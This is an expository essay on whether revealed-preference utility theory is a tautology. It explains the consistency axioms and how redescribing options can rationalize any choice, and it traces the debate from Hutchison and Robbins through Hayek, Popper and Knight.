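# The Tautology Charge Against Revealed-Preference Utility Theory

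## Options, menus, preferences and utility functions

In revealed-preference theory, economists infer what people want from what they choose. The theory's main claim is that a single, fixed ranking of options accounts for all of a person's choices. Economists write that ranking as a utility function and say that the person maximizes it. Critics object that "people maximize utility" may mean no more than "people do what they do", because economists who can describe the options however they like will always find something that the behaviour maximizes. Much of the dispute is about what justifies a theorist in counting two options as the same or as different.

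The history of the word "utility" contributes to the suspicion that the theory is a tautology. Economists once largely agreed that people decide in pursuit of pleasure, and utility was the quantity of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure that quantity and that social scientists should keep only the ordering. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, without mentioning mental states. The resulting concept is close to the Oxford English Dictionary definition that Econlib (2013) quotes, in which utility is whatever property of a thing leads someone to choose it over something else. On a quick reading, this is circular, because people choose what has more utility and utility is what makes them choose it. The formal theory claims more than the dictionary entry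 does, but explaining what it adds requires a few definitions.

### Options and choice functions

An option is something a person can choose, under a given description. A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. The domain is the set of all options over which preferences are defined, together with a rule for when two options count as the same.

Theorists have to decide how to describe the options before they prove any theorem. They normally want the options in a domain to exclude one another, but "a dog" and "a cat" do not, since a person can have both. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat may mean a dog alone rather than a cat alone or, if they already have a cat, both animals rather than just the cat. The theorist has to specify which. Dean points out to students in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* that the standard model also assumes that choice depends only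 on what is on the menu, and not on the order of presentation, a reference point or the time available for thinking. Anyone who records two occasions as "the same menu" has already decided that such differences do not matter.

A choice function C records what the chooser picks from each menu. For a menu A, C(A) is a non-empty subset of A, usually a single option, but two or more if the chooser would be equally content with any of them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* points out that a choice function can always model a decision maker's behaviour, whereas a ranking can do so only under certain conditions.

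The theory proper starts with the ranking. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". The ranking must be complete (for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x or both) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). Choices are rationalizable if some such ranking satisfies, for every menu A,

C(A) = {x in A : x ≽ y for every y in A}.

In words, the chooser picks exactly the best options on each menu, and the same ranking decides what is best every time.

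Choices can be "rationalizable" without being sensible. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines a person with a terror of odd numbers who ranks $2 above $1,001 and $1,001 above $1. This person takes $1,001 when offered $1 or $1,001, and takes $2 when offered all three sums. Most people would call that mad, but the choices are rationalizable because a single ranking generates both.

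### What a utility function records

A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function, because each option can be assigned the number of options it is at least as good as. In Dean's example, a man picks Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats, Kit Kats over Lays crisps, and Jaffa Cakes whenever they are on offer. This method gives Jaffa Cakes 3, Kit Kats 2 and Lays 1.

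The values 100,000, −1 and −2 would serve equally well, as would any other numbers in the same order, because only the order matters. The values 4, 2 and 3 would not work, since they put Lays above Kit Kats. Formally, if u represents a person's choices, then v represents them too if and only if v is a strictly increasing transformation of u. As Dean says, there is therefore no point in designing a test of whether Kit Kats have twice the utility of Lays. If the choices are consistent, some utility function that represents them makes that true and another makes it false.

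When there are infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function that represents it. Suppose each option is a pair of quantities, and a person ranks the options by the first quantity, using the second only to break ties. A utility function would have to give each value of the first quantity its own interval of numbers, with no two intervals overlapping. Each interval would contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values and only countably many rationals. The ranking is therefore the basic notion, and utility numbers are a convenient way to represent it when they exist. If "people maximize utility" has any content, it is the claim that a person uses the same ranking to choose from every menu.

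### The weak and strong axioms

Two relations can be read off a choice function directly. Write x R y if there is some menu containing both from which the person picks x; the choice then reveals x to be at least as good as y. Write x P y if, on some such menu, the person picks x and leaves y. The weak axiom of revealed preference, WARP, forbids direct reversals:

if x R y, then not y P x.

Someone who has picked x when y was available must never pick y and leave x when both are available.

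The simplest violation needs three options and two menus. Suppose a person picks a from {a, b} and b from {a, b, c}. The first choice requires a to rank strictly above b, and the second requires b to rank at least as high as a. No ranking can meet both requirements. Adding c changed the person's choice between a and b, even though the person did not choose c.

Dean illustrates this pattern with a diner in a restaurant. Offered steak tartare or chicken, the diner orders the chicken, but orders the steak tartare when frogs' legs are also on the menu. This may be rational, because a kitchen that prepares frogs' legs may be more trustworthy with raw beef. In that case "steak tartare from a kitchen with frogs' legs" and "steak tartare from a kitchen without them" are different options, and the diner's preference has not reversed. Redescribing the options is sensible here, but a theorist can do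 it for every violation of the axioms, whether or not it is sensible, and if the theorist always does so, the axioms forbid nothing.

WARP looks at options two at a time and can miss an inconsistency that runs through several. Suppose someone picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. No two options appear together on more than one menu, so no direct reversal is possible, and WARP holds. But the choices go round in a circle. The strong axiom, SARP, rules this out by forbidding cycles of any length:

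there is no chain x₁ P x₂ P … P xₙ P x₁.

How much weaker WARP is depends on which menus the researcher has seen. Suppose the researcher in the example also sees a choice from {x, y, z}. Whatever the person picks, they have already rejected it for another option in a pair. If they pick x, for example, they reject z, which they earlier chose over x. The cycle now produces a direct reversal, which violates WARP. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *Consistent Rationalizability*, credit Amartya Sen with showing in 1971 that results of this kind hold when the data include all menus of two and three options, even if they don't include every finite menu. With such data, WARP by itself guarantees a complete and transitive ranking.

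Real data are rarely so obliging. Samuelson dealt with a consumer's purchases at given prices and incomes, where the menus are whatever the consumer can afford (economists now usually test such data with a variant called GARP). Kenneth Arrow in 1959 moved to the opposite extreme and supposed that choices from every finite set were known. Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, dropped all restrictions on which menus the data contain, and found the exact condition for a ranking to exist. He called it the congruence axiom:

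if x R … R y through a chain of any length, then not y P x.

The congruence axiom replaces the single step in WARP with a chain. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state the theorem that a choice function satisfies the congruence axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking rationalizes it. For a person who always chooses exactly one option, the congruence axiom and SARP are the same condition, because choosing one option then always means rejecting the others.

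One direction of the proof is easy. If a ranking generates the choices, each option in a chain of R steps ranks at least as high as the next, so the last cannot rank strictly above the first. For the other direction, we combine all the chains into one relation, which is transitive but usually leaves some pairs of options unconnected. A theorem of Edward Szpilrajn's lets us extend this relation to a complete ranking that preserves every strict preference already in it. We then check that the ranking reproduces the person's choices. Anything chosen from a menu stands in the relation R to everything else on it, so it ranks at the top. Conversely, suppose y ranks at the top of a menu from which the person chose x. Then y is level with x, and since x R y, this is possible only if a chain already led from y back to x. The congruence axiom then requires that y was also chosen.

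The theory rules out some patterns of choice once the domain is fixed. Suppose there are three options, and a person chooses exactly one from each of the three pairs and one from the triple. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. Only six are rationalizable, one for each strict ranking of the three options. Any of the other eighteen would refute the theory for that person.

This holds only if the chosen options are exactly the best ones, as Richter's theorem requires. If they need only be among the best, then, as Nishimura and colleagues note, any behaviour can be rationalized by supposing that the person is indifferent between all options, without redescribing them. A researcher who sees only one choice from each menu therefore has to add an assumption, such as that the person is never indifferent between two options or, for consumer goods, that more is better.

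### Three complaints in one word

People who call utility theory a tautology may be making any of three complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

One complaint is that the theory is true by definition. If "she prefers x to y" simply means "she chooses x when she could have y", then "people choose what they prefer" is true in the same way as "bachelors are unmarried". Economists and philosophers disagree about whether "prefers" means this. Behaviourists treat preferences as patterns in choice, while mentalists treat them as states of mind, so people can choose without consulting them, for instance by tossing a coin. Border, who gives the coin example, also shows the appeal of the behaviourist definition. He says that if neuroscientists produced a measure of his utility that failed to predict his choices, he would argue that they had measured something other than preferences.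 But even the strictest behaviourist definition does not make WARP true, because it only determines what a person prefers on each occasion. Whether those preferences are consistent across occasions is an empirical question.

A different complaint is that no observation could refute the theory, even though it might be false. Consider the claim that every choice comes from a ranking in the chooser's mind of the options as the chooser sees them. This is not true by definition, since it is false of anyone who chose by tossing a coin. But no sequence of choices can count against it if the critic may not specify how the chooser sees the options. The same is true if a defender attributes every reversal to a change of taste since the last choice.

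The third, milder complaint is that although the theory forbids certain patterns, the data at hand could hardly have shown one. In the cycle above, the three pairs gave WARP no chance to fail, so they were no evidence for it. Border gives the example of eating at the cafeteria three days running and having a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. If these are three choices from one menu, either he is indifferent between the dishes or he has violated WARP. If they are a single choice of "burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday, sushi on Wednesday", he has done nothing that could be inconsistent. At the extreme, some economic models treat a whole life as one choice of an enormously detailed plan, which leaves a single observation and almost nothing to learn from it. Border calls these deep philosophical questions and declines to debate them.

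More data or better-designed menus can address the complaint that the tests are weak, but not the complaint that the theory is irrefutable, which arises because the domain of options is loosely specified.

### Tests of behaviour and standards of rationality

Economists also use the axioms for two different purposes. One is to test whether people choose as the theory predicts. Border quotes Hal Varian, who wanted to check a finite set of purchases for consistency, recover the preferences behind it and forecast demand at new prices. A theorem that assumes choices from every possible menu is useless for this purpose, because nobody will ever have all that data. The other purpose is to say how a person or a group ought to choose. Arrow, Sen and Charles Plott were interested at least partly in voting and other group decisions, and they wanted procedures that give consistent results. They could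 reasonably consider menus that no one will ever face, since a standard of consistency should apply to those menus too.

Behaviour can contradict the theory as a description without clearly being irrational. Suppose a drinker who dislikes sugar is offered a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain more sugar than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but strongly prefers the first cup to the last. No complete and transitive ranking fits these preferences, so the theory is false as a description of this drinker. Whether the drinker is at fault is harder to say, because a limited palate is not a mistake in reasoning.

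The usual argument for treating such patterns as faults is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. She now has her original stamp and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. A trader could exploit even the coffee drinker in a similar way, by swapping the cups one grain at a time for free and then asking for money to undo the result.

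The argument depends on some assumptions about money, chiefly that there is always a sum small enough that the collector would pay it for the next swap. It also depends on the final stamp being the same option as the first. If she values "A, after having owned C and B" differently from "A, never traded", she has not returned to where she started, because her payments have bought a different option.

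## How redescribing the options makes any pattern of choice maximizing

A defender of utility theory can rationalize any choice function by splitting one option into several, as the stamp collector could. The proof takes a few lines, and the tautology charge depends on it.

### Putting the menu into the option

We can redescribe any choice function C by replacing each option x on a menu A with the menu-indexed option (x, A), meaning "x chosen from menu A". If steak is on a menu of two dishes and also on a menu of three, it is one option in the old domain and two in the new one. The person's behaviour is the same. Wherever they chose x from A, the new record has (x, A).

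Now define a utility function on the pairs:

u(x, A) = 1 if x is in C(A), and 0 otherwise.

The proof assumes only that the person picks something from every menu. Every menu therefore has at least one option with utility 1, so the highest-utility options on it are exactly the ones the person chose, and u rationalizes the choices.

The axioms from the previous section hold automatically on the new domain. A violation of WARP requires two options that appear together on two different menus, but each menu-indexed option appears on only one. The congruence axiom, which covers longer chains, also holds. Every step x R y connects two options on the same menu, so a chain that starts on menu A stays on A. The person chose the first option in the chain from A, and a reversal would require them not to have chosen it from A.

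Consider the simplest violation of WARP, in which someone picks a from {a, b} and b from {a, b, c}. On the new domain, "a from the pair" and "b from the triple" get utility 1, while "b from the pair" and "a from the triple" get 0. These numbers do not conflict, because they belong to four different options.

Menu-indexing still leaves the theory able to forbid different choices from the same menu. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, describe a consumer who chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and rice salad over beef stew on hot ones. An observer who ignores the weather cannot write down a choice function that always gives a single dish, and adding the menu to the description does not help because the menu is the same each time. If the observer adds the weather, "beef stew in cold weather" and "beef stew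 in hot weather" become different options, and a single ranking fits the choices. A defender of the theory who doesn't know what changed can add the date instead. Each dated menu then occurs only once, so the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the person chose works again.

### Counting what each domain allows

The number of choice functions that count as maximizing depends on the domain. On the plain domain, where an option is the same on every menu, six of the 24 possible choice functions for three options are maximizing, one for each strict ranking.

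Suppose the theorist distinguishes options by the size of the menu, so that "a from a menu of two" and "a from a menu of three" are different options but "a from {a, b}" and "a from {a, c}" are the same. There are eight ways to choose from the three pairs. Two are cycles, and each of the other six fits a ranking. The triple now contains three new options, so any pick from it is compatible with any of those six. This makes 6 × 3 = 18 of the 24 patterns maximizing. The six that still fail combine one of the two cycles with any of the three picks from the triple. All 24 patterns satisfy WARP, because no two of these options appear together on more than one menu, so SARP is needed to rule out the six that fail.

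If the theorist treats the same option on different menus as different options, each of the four picks is independent of the others, so all 24 patterns are rationalizable.

Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, calculate the share of choice functions that are rationalizable on the plain domain, which shrinks quickly as the number of options grows. The number of choice functions is the product of the sizes of all the menus, while the number of rationalizable ones is the number of strict rankings of the options. With four options there are 20,736 choice functions and 24 rankings, so about one function in 860 is rationalizable. With five options there are more than 309 billion functions and 120 rankings. Utility maximization on the plain domain is therefore an extremely demanding hypothesis about a person whose choices from every menu are on record, whereas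 on the menu-indexed domain every choice function is rationalizable.

### Rules for when two choices are the same

The plain domain and the menu-indexed domain are the two ends of a range. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009 draft, published 2011) gives a framework that covers everything between them. For each option x, the theorist supplies a relation that specifies when choosing x from menu A is the same as choosing x from menu B. This must be an equivalence relation (reflexive, symmetric and transitive), so it sorts the menus that contain x into groups. The new options are x paired with each group.

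The coarsest relation treats x as the same option in every menu, so it has one group for each option and gives the standard theory. The finest relation treats x as a different option in each menu. This is menu-indexing, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues say of the consistency conditions that "their violation will become a logical impossibility". Treating x as the same option only across menus of the same size gives the domain with 18 rationalizable patterns.

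Other relations split an option only where there seems to be a reason to. For the diner who distrusts steak tartare from a kitchen that does not serve frogs' legs, chicken and frogs' legs each remain one option, and steak tartare becomes two, depending on whether frogs' legs are on the menu. The only menu of two or more dishes without frogs' legs is {chicken, steak tartare}, so the choice from that menu is now unconstrained, while the choices from the other three menus must still be consistent with one another. If the diner picks chicken from the full menu, they must also pick chicken over frogs' legs, but they may pick either dish from {steak tartare, frogs' legs}, which allows two patterns. By the same reasoning, there are two patterns if the diner picks steak tartare from the full menu and one if the diner picks frogs' legs, for a total of five. Multiplying by the two possible choices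 from {chicken, steak tartare} gives ten patterns out of 24. The diner's actual behaviour is among the ten, and the theory still excludes the other 14.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also prove that if the original choices satisfy WARP, the congruence axiom or rationalizability, then the redescribed choices satisfy it too, under any of these relations. For rationalizability, this is because a ranking of the old options also ranks the new ones, with all the versions of x tied. The converse fails, as menu-indexing shows. Splitting options can therefore remove violations but never create them, and a theorist who keeps splitting can always remove them all.

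The mathematics does not determine which relation to use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take the relation as given and intend it to track the features of a choice that the chooser cares about, not how much the chooser likes the result. Two choices that would be equally rude in different ways are still different options, even if the chooser is indifferent between them. If the choices violate an axiom under some relation, then either the relation fails to capture what the chooser cares about, or the chooser is inconsistent, or both. The choices alone do not show which, and Amartya Sen's criticism of the consistency axioms depends on this point.

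The framework also separates the tautology from a claim that behaviour can falsify. It is a theorem that for every choice function, there is some description of the options on which it is rationalizable. No behaviour could make this false, so we learn nothing about people from it. The claim that a person's choices are rationalizable when we describe the options in a particular way is falsifiable, and on the plain domain it is false for 18 of the 24 patterns. Someone who defends the theory by switching from this claim to the theorem without saying so gives up the theory's content. Critics are also wrong to cite the theorem as proof that the falsifiable claim is empty.

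### Indifference between everything

Like redescription, universal indifference leaves the theory without empirical content if, as the previous section noted, we observe only one choice from each menu and require only that it be among the best options.

Suppose apples cost £2 and pears cost £1 in May, and a shopper buys two apples and a pear for £5 when one apple and two pears would have cost £4. In June the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys one apple and two pears for £5 when two apples and a pear would have cost £4. Each month the shopper chose the more expensive of the two baskets, which suggests opposite preferences in May and June. But a utility function that gives every basket the same number fits both purchases, since no affordable basket had a higher number than the one the shopper bought.

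The usual remedy is to assume local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any basket there is another that the consumer strictly prefers. (This treats goods as divisible, so that the shopper could buy slightly more than one apple.) Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, show how the assumption turns purchases into evidence of strict preference. In May the shopper could have bought one apple and two pears with £1 to spare, so every basket close enough to that one was also affordable, including one the shopper would have liked better. The shopper bought two apples and a pear instead, and so must rank that purchase at least as high as the better basket, and therefore strictly above one apple and two pears. The June purchase implies the reverse, and no utility function can represent both rankings.

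GARP extends this test to longer chains. It forbids any sequence of purchases in which the consumer could have afforded each basket when buying the one before it, and the first basket cost strictly less than the last when the consumer bought the last. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases passes if and only if some locally non-satiated preference rationalizes it. If one does, then so does a continuous and concave utility function that increases with every good. Any finite record of purchases at fixed prices that refuted these further properties would also violate GARP, so the theory's content here comes from non-satiation.

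For choices between separate items such as dishes or stamps, "close to" means little, so the researcher needs another way to keep universal indifference from fitting every choice. The researcher can assume that the person is never indifferent between two options, as in the counts above, or can record everything the person would have been content to choose. In the second case, one refusal would refute universal indifference, because a person who is indifferent between everything would be content with anything on every menu.

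### Tastes that may change at any moment

Non-satiation convicts the shopper of inconsistency only if the shopper's tastes were the same in May and June. Write a for the number of apples and p for the number of pears, and suppose that the shopper's utility was

4a − a²/2 + p in May, and 1.5a − a²/2 + p in June.

With £5 to spend in May, p = 5 − 2a, so utility is 5 + 2a − a²/2, which is highest at two apples. In June, p = (5 − a)/2, so utility is 2.5 + a − a²/2, which is highest at one apple. Both purchases are therefore optimal. More pears are always better, so non-satiation holds in both months. The utility function differs between the months only in that each apple is worth 2.5 units less in June.

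Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, prove that this almost always works. In their model, utility is a fixed function of the whole basket plus the quantity of one good multiplied by a taste coefficient, which can be positive or negative and can change each period. If the consumer buys a different quantity of that good in every period, some set of coefficients makes all the recorded choices utility-maximizing, whatever those choices were.

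They explain the result by translating tastes into prices. Losing some of the taste for a good affects a shopper's purchases in the same way as a rise in its price. In June the shopper behaves like someone with May's tastes who faces a price of £6 for apples instead of £1 and has enough money to buy the same basket. A researcher who can choose the taste changes can therefore set these virtual prices so that the reversals disappear. Hal Varian had shown in 1988 that utility maximization loses almost all its empirical content if even one price is unknown, and letting tastes for one good change freely has much the same effect.

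Assuming that tastes are stable closes this route, but weaker assumptions preserve some of the theory's empirical content. If tastes may change for only one good, then in any group of periods in which the consumer buys the same amount of it, the purchases of everything else must satisfy GARP. If someone buys no tobacco for several years, for example, a changing taste for tobacco cannot explain inconsistent purchases of bread and milk during those years. Adams and colleagues also find the smallest taste changes that would rationalize a record of purchases. They applied this method to British tobacco spending from 1980 onwards and found that tastes had shifted further away from tobacco among more educated cohorts. The estimate is informative because they had independent grounds for thinking that tastes for tobacco had changed, and because they looked for the smallest change that would rationalize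 the purchases.

A defender may still say that a reversal shows only that the person's tastes changed, not that they failed to maximize, as Bruce Caldwell argued in 1983. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that the theorist can word the hypothesis to exclude this excuse. If the hypothesis is that one ranking of a specified domain accounts for all the choices, a reversal on that domain refutes it, whether the cause was a change of taste, new information or anything else.

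This reply works because changing tastes and redescribed options are two notations for the same thing. If a person has a different utility function uₜ at each date t, we can define U(x, t) = uₜ(x), which is a single, unchanging utility function over dated options. The translation also works in reverse, and for menus as well as dates. Assuming that tastes are stable between Monday and Tuesday therefore means assuming that an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday count as the same option. Universal indifference is different because it lets the theory fit any choice without redescribing the options.

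### Predictions about a new menu

A theory that fits every possible record cannot predict the next choice. Suppose a researcher has seen someone choose a over b and b over c. On the plain domain, the theory predicts a from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}. If the researcher distinguishes options by menu size, the theory still predicts a from {a, c} but allows any choice from {a, b, c}. With menu-indexed options, it predicts neither choice, because every option on both menus is new. With dated options, it cannot even predict that the person will choose a over b again tomorrow.

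The utility function in the proof has the same defect. Nobody can write down u(x, B) for a new menu B until the person has chosen from B, so the function only restates the recorded choices. It also cannot show which of two menus the person would rather face, because replacing 1 and 0 by 100 and 99 on some menus and leaving the others alone would fit the choices just as well. An economist therefore could not use it to find out whether banning a product would leave people worse off.

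Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, study a more disciplined version, in which a person has several rankings and may use a different one on each menu. If the number of rankings is unlimited, every choice function can be explained, because each option can have a ranking that puts it first. One fewer ranking than there are options is always enough. If b is an option the person does not choose from the full menu, each ranking can put a different one of the other options first and b second. When the person picks an option other than b, the ranking that puts that option first explains the choice. When the person picks b, the menu is not the full one, so some other option is missing, and the ranking that puts the missing option first makes b the best of what is left.

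Kalai and colleagues propose counting the smallest number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices, and treating the explanation as less meaningful the larger that number is. But when there are many options, nearly all choice functions require the maximum number of rankings, so the count seldom separates one erratic chooser from another. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) adds that the same set of rankings can explain very different choice functions. For example, suppose one ranking of three options runs a, b, c and another runs c, b, a. Either option can then be chosen from any pair, and either a or c can be chosen from all three. Together the two rankings allow 16 of the 24 possible patterns of choice, excluding only those in which b is chosen from all three options.

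The theorist can make predictions again by also stating in advance which ranking applies when. Kalai and colleagues note that the explanation in the restaurant example is attractive partly because the rule is simple. The diner uses one ranking when frogs' legs are on the menu and another when they are not. A researcher who has seen the diner choose steak tartare over chicken on a menu with frogs' legs can then predict that the diner will not order chicken when the kitchen adds fish to that menu.

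## Hutchison's charge of tautology and the replies to it

The English economist Terence Hutchison argued that economic theory was tautological, first in a short article in 1935 and then at length in his 1938 book, *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory*. He criticized all of pure theory, but he considered the maximizing individual its fundamental assumption, so the dispute was largely about utility maximization. The theorem on redescription supports part of his case better than his own arguments did, but it also shows where he claimed too much.

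### Ends, means and the pure logic of choice

Hutchison's main target was Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of how people act when they have many ends and scarce means with alternative uses. On this definition, someone who could spend a free evening gardening, mending a coat or sleeping has an economic problem, although no money changes hands. Robbins thought the basic postulates, such as that people can rank their ends, were so familiar from everyday experience that nobody who understood them would dispute them. Caldwell (1982), in *Beyond Positivism*, points out that Robbins never called the postulates "a priori" and admitted that people might disagree about their exact logical status. But Robbins did think statistics could show only where the theory applied,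 not whether it was true.

Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist whom Robbins singled out for acknowledgement, went further. In his system all action is rational, because "action" means purposeful behaviour. A person's choices can't diverge from their values either, because the choices reveal the values. If the person with the free evening sleeps, sleep ranked highest. Caldwell defends Mises against critics who call this absurd, arguing that Mises was stating a definition. The defence is fair to Mises, and it means at least one prominent economist openly held the position Hutchison was attacking.

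Friedrich Hayek, Robbins's colleague, accepted the word "tautology" before Hutchison's book appeared. In *Economics and knowledge*, Hayek (1937) applied it to the propositions of equilibrium analysis, which he thought necessarily true because they only transform their starting assumptions. One of them is that a person equalizes the marginal returns of a resource in its different uses. Someone dividing ten hours between two jobs, for example, will stop shifting hours when the last hour is worth as much in one job as in the other. Hayek called this reasoning the "pure logic of choice". He held that its propositions are true of anyone, as long as the facts are taken to be what that person believes them to be and all the decisions belong to a single plan.

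The rule applies only to decisions made under a single plan. If the person learns something new and revises the plan, the rule no longer connects their earlier decisions with their later ones. An economist who sees two conflicting decisions can therefore always say that there were two plans, just as a defender of utility theory can always add a date to the description of an option. The rule could fail only if the economist could tell, without relying on the decisions themselves, whether they belonged to the same plan.

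Hayek did not regard this as a defect. He wanted economists to finish separating the logic of choice from claims about the world, so that they could see where the factual claims were. In his example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses, while buyers save up for a certain number. Whether those plans fit together is a question of fact that depends on how people find out about one another's intentions. Economists had avoided the question by assuming a perfect market, in which everybody knows everything relevant. Hayek said this brought "economic man" back as a "quasi-omniscient individual". So he granted that the theory of a single person's choices is tautological, and placed the empirical content of economics in claims about how people learn. But he doubted that empirical research on those claims would teach economists anything new, and he and Hutchison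 disagreed strongly on this point.

### The argument of 1935 and 1938

Hutchison came to economics with an interest in philosophy. He had read Wittgenstein at Cambridge, and in London he heard lectures by Rudolf Carnap of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to tie every factual statement to observation. O'Brien (2009) relates in the memoir *Terence Wilmot Hutchison* that Hutchison showed a draft of the 1935 article to Robbins, its main target, and that the two discussed it amicably but continued to disagree. Hutchison then took a teaching post in Bonn, where he wrote the book.

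Hutchison begins the book's argument by requiring that every finished statement of science, outside logic and mathematics, be conceivably testable by observation or reducible by deduction to statements that are. Nobody needs to have tested the statement, and present techniques may not allow a test, but its truth or falsity must make some "conceivable empirically noticeable difference".

He then considered the statements of pure theory, which have the form "if p, then q", where q follows logically from p. An example is "if a household ranks all baskets of goods consistently and always buys the best it can afford, it will never reverse its choice between two baskets". A household that reverses its choice is not a counterexample, because it cannot have met the condition. The statement is true whatever households do, so it rules out no behavior. Hutchison concluded that pure theory is certain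 only because it has no empirical content. He still thought it useful, because it gives economists a precise language and lets them deduce new facts from those they know.

Economists also make predictions, such as that if the price of tea rises, households will buy less of it, *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal). Suppose the price rises and a household buys more. Perhaps its income went up, its tastes changed, or it expects tea to cost even more next month. If the economist can choose among these explanations after seeing the result, no purchase of tea can refute the prediction. Hutchison said that the *ceteris paribus* clause turns a factual statement, which could be false, into a tautology. He would allow the clause only where economists had found that a generalization held in a large percentage of cases and could clearly describe the exceptions.

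His last step is that the theory has people reach the best position open to them without explaining how they find it. An investor who sells a share the day before it doubles was presumably trying to make money. Hutchison says that when we call such an investor stupid, we mean it was stupid to expect the most money from selling, not that the investor was aiming for less. To get from "she tries to do best" to "she does best", a theorist has to assume perfect expectations about prices, incomes and tastes. Expectations that are correct as far as they go are not enough, because she could be in her best possible position without realizing it, feel disappointed and leave. Hutchison complained that an assumption of perfect knowledge "assumes most or all economic problems out of existence".

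This last step shows that the theory is unrealistic, not that it is empty. People do sell shares the day before they double, so the claim that they have perfect expectations is false, and a false claim has content. The problem of emptiness arises when economists drop this assumption without replacing it. Suppose an economist fixes the options as sums of money, and assumes that everyone prefers more to less and that tastes never change. If a man takes a bet at terrible odds and loses, an economist who can attribute any beliefs to him can say he maximized because he thought he would win. The theory then rules out only bets that lose whatever happens. Hutchison's argument therefore adds to the theorem on redescription by showing that freedom over beliefs can remove most of the theory's content even when options and tastes are fixed.

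The charge of emptiness is therefore strongest against the bare statement that people maximize utility. Someone who says only this has not specified which options count as the same, how long a ranking lasts or what the chooser believes, and can decide all three after seeing the behaviour.

Hutchison's argument from logical form does not establish that much. Caldwell shows why with a valid argument: all flounders are mammals, all mammals have wings, so all flounders have wings. The conclusion follows from the premises but is false, as anyone can see by looking at a flounder. Similarly, it follows logically that a household with a consistent ranking of grocery baskets will not reverse its choices, but whether a particular household has such a ranking is an empirical question. A theory gains empirical content when economists say what some of its terms refer to, and it keeps that content when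 it is arranged as a chain of deductions.

Caldwell also argues that a statement that cannot be refuted is not necessarily a tautology, since it may still be about the world. He thinks Hutchison could have made a good case that economists use the *ceteris paribus* clause to protect their theories from refutation, but only by showing that they regularly do so. That charge would have been about economists' habits, so settling it would require evidence about what they do when predictions fail.

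Hutchison thought that some of what economists said about utility had empirical content. He listed the diminishing marginal utility of goods, along with Gresham's law that bad money drives out good, among the empirical generalizations that science should look for.

### How much of this came from Popper

Karl Popper's *Logik der Forschung* (1934) proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. According to O'Brien, Hutchison read the book before any other English economist. The Austrian Hayek also knew it. In a footnote to his 1937 article, he cited Popper and corrected his own word "verification" to "falsification".

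Hutchison's criterion resembles Popper's but is looser. Finding a white raven would prove the statement "there is a white raven somewhere", but no number of black ravens would disprove it. The statement therefore fails Popper's test, but it seems to pass Hutchison's, since its truth could make a noticeable difference. Popper also denied that scientists establish laws by induction, whereas Hutchison described scientific laws as inductive inferences that observation could conceivably falsify but has not. O'Brien finds that in 1941 Hutchison still used "testing" and "verification" interchangeably.

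Hutchison also differed from Popper in a way that matters more for utility theory. Hutchison divided statements into tautologies and those that observation could conceivably falsify, while Popper allowed for statements that are neither, which he called metaphysical and thought could be true. The claim that each choice comes from a ranking in the chooser's mind is metaphysical in this sense if nobody specifies how the chooser sees the options. Hutchison's division leaves no room for such claims, so it obscures the difference between calling a theory unfalsifiable and calling it a tautology.

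Historians disagree about what to call his position. Caldwell says that Hutchison all but explicitly embraced positivism, and Kizilkaya (2003) quotes a doctoral thesis that presents him as a radical falsificationist influenced by Popper. Hart (2003), in *Terence Hutchison's 1938 essay*, calls both labels unfair and inaccurate, and thinks they distract from his main concern, the weaknesses of the deductive method in economics. Hart (2011), in *Terence Hutchison and the introduction of Popper's falsifiability criterion to economics*, suggests that Hutchison may have developed an original and consistent position. The looseness of his criterion fits this suggestion. He had little need to choose between falsification and verification if his aim was to stop economists from drawing large conclusions from definitions, because a definition can be neither falsified nor verified.

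### Knight on purposes and observation

The University of Chicago economist Frank Knight attacked Hutchison's book in a 1940 article, "'What Is Truth' in Economics?". He argued that the basic postulates of economics concern human purposes, which we know by understanding people rather than by observing them with our senses. He thought we know the postulates intuitively, rather than a priori or by deduction from what we observe.

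A silent film of one person handing a coin to another illustrates the difficulty. The film may show a payment, a gift, a bribe or the return of a lost coin, and the movements could be the same in each case. The viewer has to understand what the people are trying to do before classifying the act in economic terms. Alfred Stonier made a related objection in his review of Hutchison's book, saying that economic data do not exist independently of the concepts economists bring to them. Both objections apply to counting options. Whether the giver made the same choice on Monday and on Tuesday depends on whether both were gifts, and a viewer cannot tell that from the film alone.

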